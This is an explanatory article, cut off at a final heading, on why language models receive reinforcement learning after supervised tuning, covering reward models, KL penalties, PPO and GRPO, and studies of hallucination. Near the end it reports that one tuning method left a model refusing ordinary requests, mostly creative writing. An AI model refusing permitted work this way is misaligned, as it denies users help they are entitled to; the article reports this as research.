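# Why language models are trained with reinforcement learning after supervised tuning: learned rewards and verified outcomes

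## How is a language model trained by reward after it has learned from text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised tuning, often called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, it still learns to predict the next token, but in a far smaller set of example answers, or demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

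That score is the reward, and it has two main sources. One is a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgments to score any answer. Its score is called a learned reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other source is a checker, a program that checks the result against something outside the model, such as a known answer or a suite of software tests. A checker's reward is called a verified outcome, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In both cases, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

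The question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" can illustrate all the stages of training. The answer is 77. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, uses this question as an example of a problem that a program can grade. People can also judge the answers for clarity or for the working shown, so the question suits both learned rewards and rewards based on verified outcomes.

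### Learning from text and from demonstrations

Pre-training runs on one formula. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0, and a near-certain one adds almost nothing. Training nudges the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in the network, in whatever direction lowers the sum. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on post-training, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens.

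Pre-training produces a model that continues text. After the question about primes, it may well print 77. It may also print a second quiz question, because a web page with one such question often has many more. In a real example from Lambert, the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

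For supervised tuning, somebody writes down what a good answer looks like, for instance that the primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and that they add up to 77. The loss keeps its form, except that only the tokens of the answer count:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y the demonstration. The probability of a whole answer, π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this loss equals −log π(y | x). Lowering it makes that demonstration more probable. The datasets can be small. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained on them sixteen times (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

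Suppose that after this stage the model has three answers to the question about primes. With probability 0.70 it writes 78, the sum one gets by counting 1 as a prime. With probability 0.25 it writes a bare 77. With probability 0.05 it lists the eight primes, adds them up and arrives at 77. (A real model spreads its probability over far more answers than anyone could list, but three are enough to do the arithmetic by hand.)

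### Where the reward comes from

To turn human opinion into a number, researchers usually show judges two or more answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick the best. Each choice is called a preference comparison. The obvious alternative is to ask for marks out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute scores early on and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

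A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links comparisons to scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. When two answers have the same score, the judge is equally likely to pick either. When the scores differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Real judges sometimes make mistakes however large the difference, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had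 chosen at random.

To build the reward model, developers usually take the model from supervised tuning and replace its last layer, which produced token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They then train it to minimize −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer already scores 2 points higher, which changes the model little, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, which leads to a large correction. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and asked contractors to rank four to nine answers for each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together as one training item. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and they set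 it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

Suppose such a reward model gives the answer 78 a score of 0, the bare 77 a score of 1 and the worked 77 a score of 2. The model then predicts that a judge would choose the worked answer over the bare one 73% of the time, and over the wrong one 88% of the time.

A checker can assign rewards without any of this. For mathematics, Lambert describes a setup in which the model puts its final answer in a typeset box and a short search pattern extracts the number. On the question about primes, the reward is 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise, so the three answers receive 0, 1 and 1. The bare 77 gets the same reward as the one with working. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which are small trials with known results. Lambert's example is a function for Fibonacci numbers that must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and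 10. Passing every test earns 1, though some developers give partial credit.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

With a reward in hand, the natural aim would be to make its average as high as possible. The standard objective subtracts something from it:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward over answers y that the current policy writes to prompts x. In the second, π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

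KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

This average is also over the answers that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree completely, and it grows as the policy puts probability on answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat. If β is 0.5, a change that adds one nat is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than half a point.

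Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy trying different answers instead of collapsing onto one kind. It also keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was fitted, because outside that range its scores are poor evidence of how people would judge an answer. In one set of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because judges rated only the style of a passage.

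Developers choose β by trial. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, so for the style tasks they set a target distance of 6 nats for descriptive prose and 10 for cheerful prose, and adjusted β during training to maintain it. Developers can also keep the reward model relevant by collecting new comparisons on the policy's newer answers. In their runs with continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model nineteen times. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on several public language tests, so they added the ordinary next-token loss on pre-training text to the objective.

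### One step of reinforcement learning

The reward is a number assigned to a finished text. It doesn't show which parameters to change, and a checker's 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. The policy gradient method, which dates back to Williams in 1992, avoids this problem. Yang derives it in a few lines in *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on natural language processing.

For one prompt, the expected reward is Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all answers. A change in the parameters alters the probabilities π(y) and leaves the reward of each given answer where it was, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can add up that sum over every possible answer. But ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y) divided by π(y), which allows one to rewrite the sum as Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y), and this is an average over answers that the policy itself writes:

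∇E[r] = E[r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The policy gradient is an average over the model's possible answers, so it can be estimated from a sample of them. For an answer y to a prompt x, ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which supervised tuning would move the parameters if y were a demonstration. A policy-gradient step therefore resembles supervised tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward, which can be negative.

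Raw rewards make the estimate noisy. If every answer scores between 7 and 9, every sampled answer gets a push upward, the poor ones included, and only the small differences between pushes carry information. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, for which the average reward of the group will do. The result is the advantage of answer i, and the step adds up the contributions of all n answers:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁ … rₙ)

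θ ← θ + α · (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

where θ stands for the parameters and α for the size of the step. The subtraction does not bend the average direction, because giving all answers the same reward would produce no direction at all: the probabilities have to add up to 1, so they cannot all rise. (Using the group's own mean does shorten the average step, by a factor of (n − 1)/n.)

If the policy writes eight answers to the question about primes, typically six will be 78 and two will be the bare 77. With the learned rewards above, each 78 scores 0 and each bare 77 scores 1, so the average is 0.25. Each 78 then has an advantage of −0.25 and each 77 an advantage of +0.75. The training step makes 78 less probable and the bare 77 more probable. In the simplest version, every token in an answer is given the same advantage, because the answer is scored as a whole.

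The best answer, the one with its working, was not sampled, so no reward reinforced it. At a probability of 0.05, it is missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight. Its probability may still change as a side effect, since pushing 78 down frees probability for everything else and all answers depend on the same parameters. A group provides no reward signal if all eight answers are 78, which happens about 6% of the time, because every advantage is then zero.

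After the update, the policy writes new answers and the cycle starts again. Each complete answer is called a rollout. Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, unlike a fixed collection such as the demonstrations. Lambert says that training on verified outcomes may go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, compared with one or two passes in ordinary supervised tuning. The prompts also don't need new human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts at this stage and scored the answers with the reward model.

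The literature mostly uses two refinements of this step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how much a policy can gain by changing in one round. It removes the incentive to push the ratio of a sampled action's new probability to its old one beyond 1 ± ε (Yang gives 0.2 as an example of ε). In the whole-answer form that appears in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), raising the probability of a well-scored answer from 0.25 yields no further gain once it reaches 0.30, until the policy draws a new batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps this limit but changes the baseline. PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, as in the example. It then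 divides each answer's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, which turns −0.25 and +0.75 into about −0.58 and +1.73.

GRPO drops the critic mainly to save computing resources. The critic is often as large as the policy, and removing it leaves two of the three networks, the policy and the reference model, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). But GRPO usually needs many more answers per prompt, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. In the standard versions, RLHF with PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

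### Where training would end: a worked example

Suppose training could run until no further change improved the objective. Mathematics gives the resulting policy exactly:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the new policy π′, the probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective for a given prompt can then be written as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π′, where the divergence is zero.

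When β is 1, the multipliers for the three answers with learned rewards 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 1.75. Dividing each result by 1.75 gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares the multipliers.

| | Reward | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 77, bare | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
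| 77, with working | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL from the reference model, in nats | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

Even at the lower β, the wrong answer still has 13% of the probability. Putting all the probability on the worked answer would incur a penalty of 3.0 nats, or 1.5 points of reward at β = 0.5, and leave a net value of 0.5. The mixture in the last column has a higher net value of 0.83. At a much smaller β of 0.1, the policy is close to certain, giving the worked answer more than 99.9% of the probability.

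When β = 1 and the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, training multiplies the ratio of any two answers' probabilities by the odds that a judge would prefer the first to the second. The bare answer starts out five times as probable as the worked one, but the judge favours the worked one by 2.7 to 1, so the ratio falls to 1.8.

If a checker gives the three answers rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and β is 0.5, their probabilities become 0.24, 0.63 and 0.13. Probability has moved from the wrong answer to the two correct ones. Both correct answers gain by the same factor, so the answer that gives only 77 is still five times as probable as the one that shows the working.

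The formula multiplies each answer's old probability, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models seldom give any string of tokens a probability of exactly zero, so in practice sampling is the tighter limit. Suppose a fourth answer has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. At β = 0.5 its multiplier is about 485 million, and the formula assigns it roughly 99% of the total probability. But a policy-gradient step directly reinforces only answers that the policy has written, and the policy would need a million tries on average to write this one.

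Ziegler and colleagues measured how far real training falls short of the ideal. They used a small model with 124 million parameters and a known reward, a classifier's estimate that a passage was positive in tone. To approximate the ideal policy, they drew many continuations from the original model and weighted each by exp(reward/β). PPO fell well below that ideal after 2 million continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. The check worked only for modest KL divergences, because at larger ones good continuations were so rare in the original model that reweighting would have needed too many samples.

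### How the method developed

By 2015, before rewards for text were learned, researchers were already using reinforcement learning to train language systems on automatic scores such as BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied learned rewards to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and agents learned most of the tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, and needed only 5,000 comparisons to change its style. A year later Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and nearly 65,000 comparisons collected in large batches. In 2022 InstructGPT extended it to the full range of requests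 that users typed into OpenAI's test interface, and its sequence of demonstrations, reward model and PPO became the template for the field. Verified outcomes became central to training from late 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, Lambert and the other developers of Tülu 3 coined the term RLVR in November (they had first planned to call the rewards "ground truth"), and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in January 2025. Lambert dates a further shift to 2026, towards training on tasks that a model carries out over many turns. Learned rewards remain in use, and he notes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF.

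## What does training on text and demonstrations leave out?

Supervised tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning. It needs no reward model, checker or rollouts, and each demonstration gives the model a target for every token. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) recalls that when ChatGPT's success drew attention to RLHF, he was puzzled about why it was needed if models could learn to imitate good answers written by people. There are five separate reasons why imitation may not be enough, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

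### How common an answer is, and how good

The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of web pages with the question about primes gave the answer 78 and 30% gave 77, a model with the lowest possible loss would answer 78 seven times out of ten. Text contains some evidence of quality, such as reviews, corrections and votes on forum posts. But people seldom put two answers to the same request side by side and record which is better, as they do in a preference comparison.

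A good prompt recovers part of what is missing, because a model that can continue both good and bad pages will do better if the prompt looks like the start of a good one. Two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text for the untuned GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues kept the one that led to the highest reward-model score. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the opening text 71% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are gaps of 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the opening text closed about half of the gap.

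In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial task in which they could set the share of useful text exactly. The input is a string of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. In each training sequence, the input is followed by a long output with probability p and a short one otherwise. The long output gives the running product after each number, while the short one gives only the final product. For the input −1, +1, −1, the long output is −1, −1, +1 and the short one is +1.

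Both outputs are correct, but a neural network can learn to produce only the long one in reasonable time. Each step of the long output depends only on the previous result and one new number. The short output requires predicting the whole product in one step, and researchers believe that learning to do this takes exponentially many examples. The model therefore learns to write long answers correctly but guesses at random on short ones. It samples long answers at the rate p at which they appear in its training data, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% at p = 0.25.

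Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, the result is worse. A long answer always begins with the first input number, x₁, and a coin flip matches x₁ half the time, so x₁ is the most probable first token, with probability (1 + p)/2. Once the model has written x₁, the probability that a long answer will follow is

p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This exceeds one half only if p is above 1/3. At p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so the model always stops after one token and is right half the time, even though it has learned how to do the task. Transformers trained from scratch showed the same threshold. With 50 input numbers and p = 0.25, they were still at chance after nearly 13 million sequences.

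Reinforcement learning increases the share of long answers. In the simplest form used here, an algorithm called STaR, the model writes answers, a checker discards the wrong ones and the model trains on the rest. The checker keeps the long answers but discards half of the random guesses, so the share of long answers rises from p to 2p/(1 + p). Starting from 0.25, one round brings it to 0.4, which is past the threshold. The odds of a long answer double with each round, so even a share that starts at 1% passes the threshold in six rounds. In the experiments with 50 numbers, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% within a few steps, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

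The same thing happened on less artificial tasks. When a quarter of the training examples showed the working, small models multiplying five-digit numbers had almost no success under greedy decoding until reinforcement learning rapidly raised their accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and kept the reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Accuracy under supervised tuning levelled off below that of a model tuned on full reasoning, and reinforcement learning soon made up the difference. But the model must first have learned to show its working. When only 10% of the examples for seven-digit multiplication included working, none of three runs learned to produce it, so reinforcement learning could not make it more frequent.

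In these experiments, the text contains good solutions, but they make up too small a share of it for imitation to favour them. At p = 0.75, next-token training solved the parity task without any reward, so someone who could identify the long solutions and add more of them would get the same benefit. This is hard to do with real text, partly because a solution's usefulness depends on what the model can already do.

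### A wrong digit and a synonym

Suppose a demonstration ends "the primes add up to 77". At the verb, the model gives probability 0.5 to "add" and 0.5 to "sum". At the number, it gives 0.5 to 77 and 0.5 to 78. Both tokens therefore add the same amount to the loss, and training pushes about equally hard on each. For the reader, the verb hardly matters and the number decides whether the answer is right. (Tokens that surprise the model more do weigh more, but surprise is a different thing from importance.)

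A reward applies to the whole answer, so a single rollout doesn't show which token mattered. But over many rollouts, answers with "add" and answers with "sum" receive the same average reward, so the updates to those words' probabilities cancel out, while answers with 78 receive less reward on average.

Goldberg discusses a similar argument, that training on one prescribed wording penalizes others that are just as good. He found it intuitive but never fully convincing, because supervised tuning works so well in practice. There is some evidence that the loss is a poor guide to quality. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass, a sign of overfitting. They completed all sixteen passes anyway, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. The experiment doesn't show that weighting all tokens equally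 was the cause, though, and this gap has the least direct support of the five.

### The model's own mistakes

Demonstrations never include wrong answers labeled as wrong, so supervised tuning makes a wrong answer less probable only indirectly, by making other answers more probable.

Goldberg uses a result from learning theory to explain why the lack of negative feedback matters. A careless or hostile teacher who controls all the examples can leave a learner with a false rule by omitting the cases that would expose it, but a learner that proposes its own answers and is told truthfully whether they are right can discover the error itself. For example, a demonstration that the primes between 10 and 20 add up to 60 won't correct a model that counts 1 as a prime, and neither will any other demonstration that doesn't involve 1. If the model answers 78 for the sum of the primes below 20, however,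 a checker returns 0, because the correct sum is 77.

STaR trains only on correct answers, whereas GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. Tsilivis and colleagues found that both methods worked in most settings on the parity task. STaR became unstable when sampling was very random and the checker looked only at the final answer, which they attributed to the sparse reward and the lack of negative rewards. These results suggest that negative feedback makes training more robust but is not necessary for it to work.

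Demonstrations also leave out the situations that follow mistakes. During supervised tuning, the model predicts each token from error-free text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it starts a list with "1, 2, 3, 5", it has no demonstration of how to notice the error and go back. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T tokens. If it recovers immediately after every mistake, the expected number of bad tokens is εT. In the worst case it never recovers, so every token after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number grows roughly as εT²/2 while εT is small. If ε is 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens has on average 0.1 bad tokens with recovery and 4.9 without. For 1,000 tokens, the averages are 1 and 368.

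The worry about exposure bias comes from work on imitation in robotics, where a simulated car that drifts off course encounters views that the expert driver never recorded. Language models rarely stray so far from their training data. They can sometimes correct themselves, and their typical failure is to repeat a phrase, which becomes more probable with each repetition. The remedy in robotics was to let the learner drive and have the expert label the situations it got into, which brings the growth in errors back to linear. This is still supervised learning, so exposure bias is an argument for on-policy data, and reinforcement learning is only one way to use such data.

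### The demonstrator's level

Imitation trains a model to do what its demonstrators do. The model can do slightly better than any one of them. If many people make different errors, the most common answer may still be right, and greedy decoding will pick it. But the model will also learn an error that most of them share, such as counting 1 as a prime. Training on comparisons instead teaches the model to produce answers people prefer, and people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either.

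Stiennon and colleagues tested this in 2020 with Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They tuned models to imitate those summaries, trained some of them further with RLHF, and asked contractors to choose between a model's summary and the poster's own. A supervised model did slightly worse than the posters, winning 43% of the time, while a model a tenth of its size that was trained on human feedback won 61% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries, but the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model still won about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for this. However, the posters' summaries were not especially hard to beat, because the posters were writing a line or two for other Reddit users and had not been trained to summarize.

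The best-known result of this kind comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and asked contractors to compare their answers to prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The small model had been through both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. In a cleaner comparison, contractors 73% of the time preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model of the same size tuned only on demonstrations. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

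The quality of demonstrations mattered too. The researchers also tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, and another on about a million from a similar collection, T0. These models won 30% and 27% of the time, respectively, against the one tuned on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. When a supervised model loses to one trained with rewards, the first thing to check is therefore whether its demonstrations suited the task.

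The summaries are better evidence than the 73% that judgments took the model past its demonstrators, because the judges of the summaries compared the model with the demonstrators directly. The 73% does not prove this, because the second stage also added more human work, in the form of the contractors' rankings, and trained the model on its own answers, which might have repaired exposure bias.

### Questions the model cannot answer

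The last argument comes from a talk that John Schulman of OpenAI gave in 2023. Goldberg wrote it up that April. He considered it the core reason for using reinforcement learning because he thought it showed that supervised tuning is not just inefficient but also teaches a model to make things up.

Suppose a model is tuned on the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the correct answer, "Hubbard County". If the model already has this fact from pre-training, tuning teaches it to answer questions from what it has stored, as the trainer wants. If it lacks the fact, it may memorise this one answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise and learn to produce a plausible place name whether or not it has any grounds for one. The harm arises because the model lacks the fact, and the trainer can't detect this by reading the demonstration, which is correct either way.

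Demonstrations of "I don't know" have the opposite fault, because they teach the model to decline questions it could have answered. Copying a stronger model's answers has both faults, because the two models know different things. Under reinforcement learning, a made-up answer is usually wrong and scores badly, regardless of which facts the model knows. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on how the reward scores "I don't know". Goldberg limits the argument to questions a model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to stories, or to summaries and translations, where the prompt supplies the facts.

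The short answers in the parity experiment have much the same effect. They are all correct, but the transformer cannot compute them, so it learns from them to guess at random in the format of an answer.

One of two objections that readers raised in the comments under Goldberg's post pointed to a figure in the InstructGPT paper. In it, the supervised models made things up less often than both the untuned GPT-3 and the models trained with RLHF, which appears to contradict Schulman's argument. Another commenter replied that the figure pools models of all sizes. According to this reply, when the results are split by size, the supervised model does better only at 175 billion parameters, and its advantage there is smaller than RLHF's gains in following instructions and constraints.

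The reply concedes the point for the largest model, which matters most. But the figure is a poor test of the argument because it counts invented information in tasks such as summarization, which Goldberg leaves out and where the prompt contains everything the model needs. Ouyang and colleagues also report results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test common misconceptions and that a model must answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of answers that automatic graders rated truthful, and the percentage they rated both truthful and informative.

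| | Truthful: 1.3B | 6B | 175B | Truthful and informative: 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 31 | 22 | 28 | 19 | 19 | 25 |
| Supervised tuning | 32 | 44 | 52 | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| RLHF | 55 | 59 | 76 | 52 | 57 | 75 |
| RLHF plus pre-training loss | 30 | 48 | 71 | 29 | 46 | 69 |

Supervised tuning did not make these models less truthful on TruthfulQA. At 175 billion parameters, it nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, though almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. RLHF raised both the share of truthful answers and the share that were truthful and informative, except in the smallest model with the added pre-training loss. These results count against the simple claim that demonstrations teach falsehood. They are weaker evidence about whether demonstrations teach models to invent facts, because a wrong answer on TruthfulQA is usually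 a myth that the model has read many times.

The second objection was that Schulman assumes tuning adjusts the model only lightly. If tuning can change every parameter, the model should learn the new fact, as it does in pre-training.

### Tests with unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of including facts that the model lacks in tuning. They asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 each question under ten prompts, taking its most probable answer and sixteen random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. The question about Benedict is one of theirs, and the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the tuned models on other questions.

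The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. When training stopped at the best moment, after five to ten passes over the data, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy. By fifty passes, the model had fitted all the data, and the unknown facts had made it much less accurate. Of the questions the original model reliably got right, a model tuned only on unknown facts answered 96% correctly when training stopped early and 56% after fifty passes. A model tuned only on facts the original knew well stayed above 98%. A straight line fitted the results across all the runs well, with test accuracy about 8 points lower if the model had learned a training set of only unknown facts, and about 7 points higher if it had learned one of only known facts.

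So the second objection fails in part. The model can learn the new facts, but it loses some facts it had before. This doesn't quite match Schulman's prediction, because his argument concerns questions beyond the model's knowledge, while Gekhman and colleagues found that the model got worse at questions it could already answer. The model may have learned a habit of guessing, or the new facts may have overwritten the old ones.

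In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other. Tuning all the parameters of smaller open models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on known facts outside the training set by about 15 percentage points. Tuning on known facts alone did not lower it. They then taught a model that fictional places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If tuning on unknown facts simply teaches a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on the older facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4.

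With 10,000 facts, they varied the names in four steps. The loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the new places came closer to those of real cities. They explain this by treating memory as a store in which similar subjects share space. In a simplified model of that store, learning a new fact shifts the scores for an old subject in proportion to how much the two subjects' representations overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also moves Milan a little towards Greece.

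This is strong evidence about forgetting but weaker evidence against Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before tuning, so their experiments don't measure guessing on questions it could never answer. A model could also learn to guess only about places with odd identifiers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a more relevant finding from 2024 that tuned models, when asked questions they cannot answer, imitate the responses that the tuning data gave to unknown examples. This is close to what Schulman's argument implies.

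*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of his prediction on ordinary tuning data. The researchers took 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers, split the answers into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each factual claim, twice each. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the questions produced an answer that supported it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test. Another model then rewrote the answers into versions with only known claims, only unknown claims or equal numbers of both. Each version of the training data had the same prompts and the same number of refusals, 302. The researchers then asked each tuned model for short biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

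| Share of known claims in the tuning data | Refusals, out of 500 | Claims with support | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose demonstrations stayed within its knowledge refused often. The other two kept answering, and about 60% of their claims were unsupported. This reproduces the behaviour Schulman described on realistic data. Demonstrations in which half the claims were unknown to the model did as much damage as those in which all were. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, and the demonstrations with only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, because such claims were rarer.

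The experiment also weakens Goldberg's conclusion. He argued that trainers must use reinforcement learning because they cannot tell which facts a model has learned, and so cannot avoid demonstrations that go beyond them. But Becker and colleagues estimated what the model had learned by querying it, then corrected the demonstrations to match, using only supervised tuning. Replacing the human answers with the base model's own unchecked answers takes less computation, but it brought no improvement over ordinary tuning. The full method requires many model calls for every answer, and it tends to make the model too cautious. On a test of instruction following, the tuned model refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing.

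The later stages of training can have a similar effect. OLMo 3 7B is an open model whose developers published a version after each stage. On the same biographies, the version after supervised tuning refused 9 times, and 31% of its claims had support. After training on preference comparisons, it refused 200 times, and 46% of its claims had support. After training on verified outcomes, it refused 229 times, and 52% of its claims had support. When Becker and colleagues applied their supervised method to the same base model, it refused 120 times, and 47% of its claims had support. On a second test, covering people, places and products that often have no Wikipedia page, the supervised method scored 83% and the fully trained model scored 79%. Nobody has yet tested whether combining the two approaches improves results more than either does alone.

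## How much does one reward teach, compared with text?

Reinforcement learning can supply some of what demonstrations leave out, but each reward carries very little information. A checker returns a single 0 or 1 after a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens, while text gives the model a target at every token. In information theory, learning that an event with probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss gives 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10.

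### Bits per token

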